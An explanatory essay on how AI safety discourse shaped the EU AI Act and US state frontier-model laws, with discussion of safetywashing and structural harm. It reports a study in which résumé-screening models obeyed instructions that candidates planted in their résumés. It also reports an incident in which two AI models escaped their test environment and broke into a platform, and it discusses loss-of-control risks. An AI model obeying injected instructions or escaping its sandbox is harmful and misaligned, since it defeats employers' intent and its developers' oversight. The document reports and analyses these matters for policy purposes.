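# How AI safety discourse has shaped regulation, and how safety labels can legitimise harmful deployments

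## What "safety" means in AI policy

AI safety is the research field and policy movement that aims to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, especially catastrophic harm. Researchers used the term for years before governments adopted it. In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes around the same time. The European Union and California have since passed laws that put safety duties on developers of the most capable models. Companies also use the word "safety" in their policies and product announcements.

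People who use the word "safety" in AI policy do not share a definition. At a US National Science Foundation workshop, participants' definitions ranged from a drone not hitting the ceiling to "avoiding catastrophic failures" (*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, 2025). Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls safety a "boundary object", a concept loose enough for different groups to cooperate around without agreeing on what it means. That looseness helps diplomats who need a joint declaration, but it makes it harder for someone told that a product is safe to work out which danger the speaker has ruled out.

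### Four meanings in the same texts

Engineers and product regulators use "safety" to mean protecting people's health and bodies. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) uses the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 as a yardstick. The standard defines safety as the absence of intolerable risk, and measures risk by how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A safe product can therefore still carry some risk, and somebody has to decide how much society will tolerate. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) adds that engineers in this tradition count harm to human health, property and the environment, and that they judge a system only in the setting where it is used.

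The AI safety field focuses on catastrophe, including the loss of human control over an AI system. Singhal notes that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act counts a model's escape from the control of its developer or user as a catastrophic risk. Wang traces this worry to a 1960 essay by Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, so it did not grow out of product law. The two traditions can lead to different judgments of the same model. Wang compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, whose safety principle covers discrimination and bias, with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill (later vetoed) about mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could satisfy either one and fail the other.

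Legislators also use "safety" to mean protecting users, especially children, from products that exploit them. Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age or disability in ways likely to harm them. The harm is often psychological and can occur without any fault in the software. For example, a companion chatbot that keeps a lonely teenager talking all night may be working as its designers intended.

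Security, finally, is about attackers. A computer security policy divides a system's states into authorised and unauthorised ones, and a breach is any entry into an unauthorised state. The system's owner writes that policy, whereas society decides what risk is tolerable in the engineer's sense. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) reserves "safety" for unintended harm that involves no adversary. Official usage is less strict. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment first mandated at the Bletchley summit, defines a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm through malfunction or malicious misuse, so it includes harm from adversaries. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025.

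Singhal argues that most of what frontier developers and their regulators call safety is really security, because the developer writes the thresholds and then checks whether the model stays inside them. This argument seems right about who sets the standards but is weaker as a criticism of what they require, since a limit on a model's help with biological weapons does protect outsiders. Singhal concedes that such limits can lower real risk, though they don't prove that the whole system is safe.

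### One hiring tool, several verdicts

Software that selects which job applicants a recruiter should interview would pass with almost no testing under three of the four meanings of safety. It cannot physically injure anyone, so a product-safety engineer would have little to object to. Its users are recruiters, not children. If it has no other powers, it will not cause mass casualties or escape its developer's control.

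The security of an AI résumé-screening tool depends on how the employer sets it up. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, ran four language models on 210 résumés across 14 job roles. They varied the names to suggest different races, ethnicities and Indian castes while holding qualifications fixed, and found little or no bias. They then tried to subvert the screening. Without explicit controls, the risk that a model would comply was about 65% for unauthorised override requests from insiders and about 96% for instructions that candidates wrote into their résumés. Telling the model who had permission to change the rules, and separating résumé text from instructions, could cut those risks to 1% and below 6% respectively, though the benefit varied by model. An employer could therefore pass a name-bias audit and still use a tool that shortlists applicants who write instructions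 to the model into their résumés.

Conversely, a model can be secure against attackers and still discriminate. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models on pairs of candidate profiles that were matched to real job postings and differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model from 2023, advanced candidates with distinctively white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Every later model showed either no significant gap or a gap in the opposite direction, of up to 3.01 points. Even perfect security would not have stopped the 2023 model from discriminating. None of the four meanings of safety, taken strictly, covers this discrimination, but the Blueprint's broader principle does.

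### Structural harm

Discrimination of this sort is a structural harm, a kind of harm that many safety rules handle badly. Structural harm comes from how institutions use a system across many people and groups, and it may be invisible in any single output or malfunction. A malfunction is a failure to operate as the developer or user intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Misuse is when a person uses a system for a harmful end, as when a fraudster uses a cloned voice. Structural harm can occur without either.

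The distinction goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that talk of accidents and misuse focused attention on the last step in a causal chain. They ask whether the risk would fall much if one person, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer, behaved differently. If it would stay about the same, the cause is structural, meaning that it lies in the surrounding incentives. They apply this test to a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, which commentators first blamed on poor machine vision. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

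Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses nearly the same test, defining structural risks as harms that would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls. It then concentrates on misuse and misalignment, on the grounds that structural risks are a much bigger category and often need individual remedies. This is a reasonable way to divide up research, but it means that a developer can carry out a serious safety programme and leave most structural harm to others.

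*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes one such harm. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, threatening their revenue and press freedom. A search engine can do this while working as designed, and nobody could detect it from a single page of results.

Writers disagree about which harms are structural. By DeepMind's test, one employer's biased screening tool is not a structural risk, because fixing the tool would fix the problem. Critics of AI safety usually do count it, because the bias follows an existing social hierarchy. The harm is more clearly structural when many employers buy the same software and all reject the applicants it marks down. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for something close to structural harm, such as disruption of labour markets, but the EU AI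 Act uses the term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

### Safety labels

A safety label is any word, legal status, mark, certificate or score used to tell others that a system is safe. The simplest kind is a vendor's claim that its software is safe or free of bias. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Raghavan and colleagues, who found that hiring software vendors' claims to have reduced bias often did not match any technically defensible definition of fairness.

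A label can also be a legal status. The EU AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk and requires a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Conformity carries more weight than a vendor's claim that its system is safe, but it covers only the requirements that legislators wrote into the Act.

Certificates and scores come from tests or audits, such as the bias audits New York City has required for automated hiring tools since July 2023. The value of a certificate or score depends on who runs the test and what happens to bad results. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece from a Dutch research programme, cites the Peanut Corporation of America, which operated under a certification system. When its peanuts tested positive for salmonella, the chief executive had staff retest them until they got a negative result,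 and nine people died.

### Deepak P.'s argument

The link between labels and structural harm is the subject of a short polemic by a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*. The argument has three steps:

1. Policymakers treat an AI system as safe when it does nothing visibly wrong and nothing unexpected.
2. Structural harm is often neither visible nor unexpected.
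3. Harmful AI can therefore carry the label "safe AI".

The claim about policymakers needs evidence from statutes, drafts and the mandates of public bodies. Deepak P. offers some evidence, but it is thin because none of it is a legal rule. Two working groups at the US AI Safety Institute had titles about red-teaming (staged attacks on a system to find its weaknesses) and "safety & security". In a December 2023 press release, the European Parliament applied the word "safe" to AI, whereas the 2021 draft of the AI Act had mostly referred to the safety of persons. Fearnley and Habli provide evidence against the claim by quoting the British institute, which lists "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination" among the properties relevant to safety. Deepak P. answers that such phrases appear in the preambles and hardly ever reach the operational parts, which readers can check in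 the legal texts.

The claim about harm needs evidence about deployments. Deepak P. imagines a system that rejects an applicant for reasons that track gender or race. Nobody hacked the system and it may have passed its quality checks, yet the applicant has to prove discrimination from a decision that came with no explanation. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5-turbo treated the two candidates differently in only 1,396 of 24,024 pairs, favouring the white-named candidate in 953 and the Black-named one in 443. The auditors saw this pattern easily, but no rejected individual could have. The harm is therefore "invisible" to the person harmed, though the right test can reveal it if somebody has the access and the duty to run it.

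Companies do not often volunteer the information. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to the involved companies' filings with the US securities regulator. The filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but for only 2% of "social system harms", meaning damage to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Securities law requires companies to disclose only risks that matter to investors, so the gap reflects the rule at least as much as any wish to conceal.

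The conclusion is that harmful systems *can* carry the label. Showing that they do would require cases in which someone called a particular system safe and that system did structural harm. Deepak P. names predictive policing, insurance pricing and pay-setting for gig workers as candidates, but does not show that anyone has defended them as safe.

### Safetywashing and its relatives

Safetywashing means presenting work or products as safer than the evidence shows, or ordinary capability gains as safety gains. The term's best-known source is *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong that adapted it from greenwashing, the practice of making a company look kinder to the environment than it is. Scholl worried that as money and attention flowed into AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), more people would make their projects look like alignment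 work to attract both. The post's example was a start-up that trained models to operate other software and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence".

Safety washing is closely related to ethics washing. *beware safety washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a Forbes definition of ethics washing as "lip service or window dressing" in place of real concern for ethical principles. In both practices, talking is easier than acting. But ethics washing professes values, which it is hard to prove a company does not hold, whereas calling a product safe makes a claim about danger that customers and regulators may rely on and that somebody may be able to test. Safety washing can also mean passing off a more capable model as a safer one, which has no obvious counterpart in ethics washing.

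A commenter on the same post raised the best objection to the term. The commenter argued that anyone can look up a firm's carbon emissions, but with AI "we don't know what the correct approach to safety is", so people could use the accusation to attack those who merely favour a different approach. The post's author accepted this risk but doubted that the right conduct on climate or animal welfare is as settled as the commenter implied.

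Events have proved the commenter right. The post counts talking about safety as safety-washing when the speaker means that a model is unbiased and not hateful. AlgoSoc made the opposite charge, that the Bletchley summit's attention to superintelligence was safety-washing because it drew attention away from documented harms. Each camp describes the other's priority as a distraction. The objection is much weaker against a specific claim that a system keeps a particular harm below a stated level in a particular use. Such a claim can be false whatever one thinks about research priorities, and researchers have proposed a statistical test for one form of safety-washing.

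### A concept that has broadened

People disagree about AI safety partly because the word "safety" has come to cover more. Fearnley and Habli borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual expansion of harm-related concepts such as bullying and trauma. They start from the engineering definition of safety and find that, in AI, the term has expanded to include new kinds of harm, namely systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder harms, such as damage to mood and emotional wellbeing.

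Fearnley and Habli see gains in this broader concept of safety. Assessors who use it look at people and institutions as well as code. Developers who write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, have to specify which harms they mean and for whom they have reduced them. The drawbacks are disputes within the field and a loss of focus. John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's institute for AI ethics, complained that the Bletchley declaration stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". Blurring safety with other good properties also makes safetywashing easier. Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the change is progress overall.

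Their evidence is a selection of telling quotations, with no count of how usage changed over time, and their account depends heavily on where the history starts. If it starts with Wiener's essay instead of engineering standards, fear of catastrophe was present from the beginning, and two traditions seem to have merged under one name. Usage has also shifted in more than one direction. Bengio and colleagues included bias in hiring tools in the scope of their 2025 report, but confined the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to other bodies.

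## How safety language changed the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two and a half years before the Bletchley summit. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly note on the drafting history, explains why the Commission sought binding rules. An expert group had pointed out gaps in the law, civil society organisations wanted mandatory obligations, and some companies wanted legal certainty. The 2021 draft already used the word "safety" throughout because the Commission had modelled it on the law for toys, machinery and medical devices.

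### A product safety law

The EU calls this body of product law the New Legislative Framework. For a toy train, it works like this:

1. Legislators write essential requirements in general terms. A toy must not poison or choke a child.
2. European standards bodies turn the requirements into technical standards, such as a limit on lead in paint.
3. The manufacturer checks the toy against the requirements, a step called conformity assessment. For some riskier products an independent assessor, known as a notified body, has to take part.
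4. The manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the toy and may then sell it anywhere in the EU.
5. National authorities can test toys already on sale and order dangerous ones off the market.

Companies do not have to follow the standards, but following one that the EU has published in its Official Journal creates a presumption of conformity with the matching obligations, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains.

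The AI Act holds all "high-risk" systems to the same requirements on data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Some systems count as high-risk because they are safety components of products that EU law already covers, such as medical devices. Others count because they are used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as education, credit scoring and policing. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example.

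A CE mark on hiring software rests on the vendor's own assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act that July, notes that biometric systems are currently the only Annex III uses assessed by outside bodies. Self-assessment is normal in product law, and many toys are sold on that basis. But faults in hiring software are harder to notice than a broken toy, because rejected applicants cannot see how the software ranked everyone else.

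The European Commission had a constitutional reason for using product law. It based the proposal mainly on Article 114 of the EU's founding treaty, which lets the EU harmonise national rules to keep the single market working. In the explanatory memorandum to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* proposal, the Commission warned that some member states were considering their own rules to make AI safe, and that differing national rules would fragment the market. Safety was therefore both an aim of the law and part of the EU's argument that it had the power to pass it.

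This model suits some harms better than others. Carey's *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) describes the Act as a hybrid of product safety and fundamental rights law, and observes that a threat to life from a medical device is much easier to quantify than a threat to democracy or rights. A standards committee can agree on a limit for lead more easily than on how much unequal treatment of job applicants is acceptable, and engineers are not obviously the right people to decide the latter.

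### Did "safety" move from people to the AI?

Deepak P. argues that the enthusiasm for AI safety in late 2023 changed what "safety" meant in the Act. In the 2021 draft, it mostly meant the safety of people. In its press release on the December 2023 deal, Parliament promised AI that would itself be safe and would respect fundamental rights and democracy. From this contrast, Deepak P. concludes that the safety of people had arguably become less of a priority.

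This comparison is flawed because it sets a draft statute against a press release. The press release is better compared with the Commission's explanatory memorandum of April 2021, which summarised its aims. The first objective was to "ensure that AI systems placed on the Union market and used are safe" and that they respect fundamental rights law. Parliament's sentence from 32 months later is nearly the same.

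Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) prints the three negotiating positions side by side, including the recitals, the numbered paragraphs in which EU legislators explain a law's reasons. Recital 1 of the Commission's version gives the law's purpose as improving the internal market and names "health, safety and fundamental rights" as the public interests it protects. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, left that recital unchanged in December 2022. In June 2023 Parliament moved the uptake of "human centric and trustworthy" AI to the front and added democracy, the rule of law and the environment to the protected interests. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) kept much of Parliament's wording and added a purpose clause to Article 1, where the Commission's 2021 draft had none. In all these versions, "safety" in the stated purpose means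 the safety of people, which AI might damage.

The 2021 draft also contained the other usage. Recital 2 mentioned national rules to ensure that AI "is safe", and Parliament changed this to "trustworthy and safe" five months before the Bletchley AI safety summit. The summit therefore cannot have introduced the idea of safe AI to the Act. If anything, safety lost prominence in the purpose clause, which now lists more values alongside it.

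The operative articles of the 2021 draft defined a "safety component" in terms of the health and safety of persons or property. When legislators revised the definition in 2026, they kept that reference but narrowed the term, so that functions meant only for convenience, user assistance or better performance do not count as safety functions. Fewer systems will be high-risk as a result, but the revision did not shift protection from people to machines.

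Legislators also added rights between 2021 and 2024. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private ones to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems. The rejected job applicant in Deepak P.'s example had no such right under the 2021 draft, so in this example the law moved in the opposite direction from the one Deepak P. feared.

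Deepak P.'s claim therefore does not hold for the Act's general vocabulary. It is more plausible for the rules on general-purpose models, which legislators added during the negotiations.

### Systemic risk

The 2021 proposal regulated AI systems according to their intended purpose. That works for software that marks exams, but is hard to apply to a model that can write poems, marketing copy and computer code. Negotiators noticed the problem before ChatGPT was released. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a compromise text from November of that year, mainly left general-purpose systems outside the law until somebody gave them a regulated purpose. The Council's position of December 2022 reversed this approach, proposing to apply adapted high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that others might put to high-risk uses. Governments adopted it six days after ChatGPT's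 release, too soon for the chatbot to have caused the change.

ChatGPT did change later versions of the Act. In June 2023 Parliament proposed duties for developers of all "foundation models", its name for large models that can be adapted to many tasks. They would have had to identify and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The December 2023 deal replaced this with two tiers. Developers of all general-purpose models have documentation and copyright duties. Developers of the most capable models have further duties because these models pose "systemic risk", a concept that, as Carey rightly says, arrived late.

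The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. These capabilities must match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the technology improves. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

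To make this workable, legislators added a presumption. A model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, meaning basic arithmetic steps, to train it. Engineers often estimate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would just cross the line, since 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵. Its developer must notify the Commission, but may argue that the model's particular characteristics mean that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

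Compute is a crude measure of danger. It doesn't reflect how many people use a model or what they use it for, and better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute. But a developer can calculate it before releasing the model, and a regulator can check it. Carey objects that the threshold sorts models into only two groups, and so abandons the Act's principle of matching the burden to the risk.

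Article 55 sets out four duties for providers of models above the threshold. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack.

### The fight over model duties

The best argument for regulating models is that their developers are the ones who can fix them. A small company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model cannot retrain that model and often cannot inspect it, so duties that fall only on the small company do not address problems in the model itself. People who usually disagree about which AI risks matter most made this argument. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with catastrophic risk, pressed for the Act to cover general-purpose AI. The AI Now Institute and other critics of big technology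 companies, including Timnit Gebru, did the same in an April 2023 brief that described harms already happening.

Opponents of binding rules for foundation models thought the Act should remain a product safety law. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, argued in November 2023 that the early Act had been about product safety and that duties should fall on applications, where the harm occurs. That month, France, Germany and Italy proposed governing foundation models through codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. This position deserves more respect than it usually gets, because a general-purpose model has no single use for which its safety can be tested, and fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on a young European company than on Google.

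In a September 2022 paper, which *Time* magazine made public in June 2023, OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The final Act does not class general-purpose models as high-risk, but this does not prove that OpenAI's paper was the reason, because several governments held the same view. The Future of Life Institute got the duties it wanted for the most powerful models, but its influence is also unproven because many others had asked for them too.

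The recitals are better evidence of where the safety language came from. Recital 110 of the adopted text (European Parliament and Council, 2024) lists dangers that "international approaches" have identified, including problems of control and alignment with human intent, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also lists harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy. Much of the wording closely follows a code of conduct that the G7 governments issued in October 2023, which in turn resembles the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made to the White House that July. So the vocabulary of the AI safety field reached European law at least partly through documents that companies had already accepted.

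*The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, attacks longtermism, the view that policymakers should give priority to the far future. It argues that people who care only about preventing extinction cannot weigh that goal against others, such as health, education and the benefits of AI itself. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had mentioned extinction in a 2023 speech, but CEPS welcomed its absence from the Act and thought EU regulators "have not been swayed". CEPS is right that the Act does not mention extinction, but recital 110 includes the underlying concerns about control, in more modest language.

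Carey's more fundamental criticism is that the Act asks companies to define the danger. Legislators did not know which risks the most capable models would pose, so they wrote a broad category and left providers to specify what it covered. Carey fears that models whose developers comply will gain a reputation for safety while it remains unsettled whether the risks exist and how large they are. The defence is that nobody in 2023 could write a detailed standard for models that did not yet exist, and a law that tried would have become outdated. This seems a fair reason to leave the details until later, but it does not explain why companies should have such a large role in settling them.

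### Which risks the Code of Practice made mandatory

The Act left those details to a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to show how they meet their duties. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and about a thousand organisations and individuals took part. Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired one of the working groups on systemic risk, so AI safety researchers directly influenced the Code.

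The first draft, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks:

- offensive cyber capabilities
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- automated AI research
- persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale discrimination

By the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in March 2025, companies still had to consider four risks: cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights had moved to a second, optional list.

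The drafters relied on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. A model does not need to be especially capable to discriminate. The study by Gao and colleagues gives the drafters some support, since the only one of the fourteen models that favoured white-sounding names was also the oldest. It is much more plausible that advanced capability makes a model useful to someone designing a weapon. Other parts of the Act and anti-discrimination law also deal with biased hiring.

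Critics pointed to the same definition, which names fundamental rights and refers to a model's reach. If thousands of employers use products built on one model, a small bias in that model affects far more people than a large bias in one company's software. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act told the Commission that making the assessment of these risks optional would rewrite what legislators had agreed. Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process, saying the Code did too little to protect access to reliable information.

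The final text of July 2025 gave the critics part of what they wanted. Companies that sign must always treat the same four risks as systemic. They must also go through a process to identify others, starting from five broad types of risk. One of these is risk to fundamental rights, and the Code's examples include non-discrimination and privacy. The optional list is gone, but a signatory may still look into discrimination, conclude that the risk is not systemic and go no further. It may not decide that weapons risk is irrelevant to a model above the threshold. The critics have the better reading of the definition, which covers reach as well as capability, but the accusation of ignoring rights is weaker against the final Code than against the draft they criticised.

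The chapter containing these rules is titled "Safety and Security", and it does use "safety" to describe the model and its developer's precautions. Deepak P.'s claim about a shift in meaning fits this chapter much better than it fits the Act, although the chapter appeared more than a year after the article.

xAI signed the Code's chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, arguing that it went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty.

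### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their sale and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

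The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models.

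The limits of this supervision had already become clear in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Asked about incidents with OpenAI's agents on 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

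The power to recall a model is strong, but few staff are available to build the case that a recall would require. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. The amending law of July 2026 requires the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The high-risk rules have gone more slowly. The compliance standards for companies and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were both late. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact points for market surveillance, although the deadline was August 2025.

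The Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, published on 19 November 2025, proposed delaying the Act's high-risk duties. Parliament backed fixed new dates by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those duties were due to start.

| Rules | Start date in the 2024 Act | Start date now |
|---|---|---|
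| First eight prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
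| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Legislators kept the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including the catastrophic-risk duties, on schedule and postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The delay affects most of the duties that protect people from discriminatory hiring, credit or policing systems. It also affects rules for AI in medical devices and critical infrastructure, which concern physical safety, so legislators did not single out rights for delay.

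Supporters of the delay had a practical case because, as the law firm Cooley notes in its summary, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, companies would otherwise have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks. Legislators also tightened some protections. They banned "nudifier" apps and let more companies process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. They rejected a Commission proposal that would have let providers skip registration after deciding for themselves that a system for a listed use was not high-risk.

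European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, called the Commission's wider Digital Omnibus package a major rollback of EU digital protections. The European Parliament and Council say their changes to the AI Act leave the level of protection intact. That may be true once the requirements apply, but it is hard to accept for the 16 months by which the Annex III requirements have been delayed. Data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply during the delay, but neither requires a vendor to carry out the Act's conformity assessment before selling a hiring tool.

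The delay also widens a gap that Carey identified. The Act addresses systemic risk in the model, but people encounter the model inside a product, and many products that are not classed as high-risk escape close oversight. The amending law helps a little by putting the AI Office in charge of most systems that developers build on their own models. National authorities still oversee a hiring tool that another company builds on the same model, and the high-risk classification that would trigger the tool's duties does not apply until December 2027. The new right to an explanation also depends on that classification, so a rejected applicant probably could not use it before then.

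A vendor that puts a résumé-screening system on the market before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same system without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed, but the Act sets no such deadline for systems intended for private employers.

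## How company safety pledges became American law

Congress has not passed a general law on AI safety. The binding American rules for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, come from California, New York and Illinois. All three states built their laws around the safety framework, a kind of document AI companies had devised for themselves.

### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first well-known safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The details differ, but the basic procedure is much the same:

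1. The company lists the dangers it will test for, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model acting outside human control.
2. It sets a capability threshold for each danger. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make or use a weapon of mass destruction.
3. It tests new models against the thresholds.
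4. If a model reaches a threshold, the company adds safeguards before releasing it, or holds it back until the safeguards are good enough.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with tighter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold. A framework can therefore lead a company to add safeguards before anyone is sure how dangerous a model is. But the company also chooses which dangers the framework covers, sets the thresholds and judges the results of its own tests, and until 2026 no American law required it to have a framework.

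### From Bletchley to Seoul

Governments took up the idea quickly. Before the Bletchley summit of November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed a non-binding declaration that frontier developers have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and several companies voluntarily agreed to let governments test models before release.

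The promises became more specific at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and to say at what point a risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. Legislators in California and New York later tried to turn a version of this last promise into law, but none of the three state laws enacted so far contains it.

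### From safety institutes to security institutes

Britain and the United States created their AI safety institutes so that governments could test models themselves instead of relying on what companies told them. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It had no power to block a release and depended on companies' cooperation. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release.

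The British and American governments both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. At the Paris summit that February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Three days later Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its remit centres on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

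The change affected work on catastrophic risk less than the new names suggest, because both institutes kept testing for weapons and hacking capabilities. Work on bias lost more, because the British institute had previously treated bias as a safety issue.

### The 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It applied the safety field's idea that a government should learn about dangerous capabilities early. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry, to require companies to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the EU AI Act. Companies had to describe how they protected the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and share the results of red-team tests. The order defined the models of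 concern partly by their potential to help make weapons, attack computer systems or evade human control through deception.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting duty. But states had reused its definitions. Inside Global Tech, a law blog, noted that California's SB 1047 drew on the order's concepts. The bill's definition of a computing cluster repeats the order's figures for network speed and computing capacity, and every state law described below uses the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Biden's order had also told federal agencies to deal with discrimination, workers' rights and privacy. The states' frontier laws left those subjects out, though Colorado passed a separate law on algorithmic discrimination in May 2024.

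### SB 1047 and its veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. He called it a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, opens with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies listed risks ranging from "further entrenchment of existing inequalities" to manipulation and misinformation, loss of control and human extinction. The bill covered only the catastrophic risks on that list.

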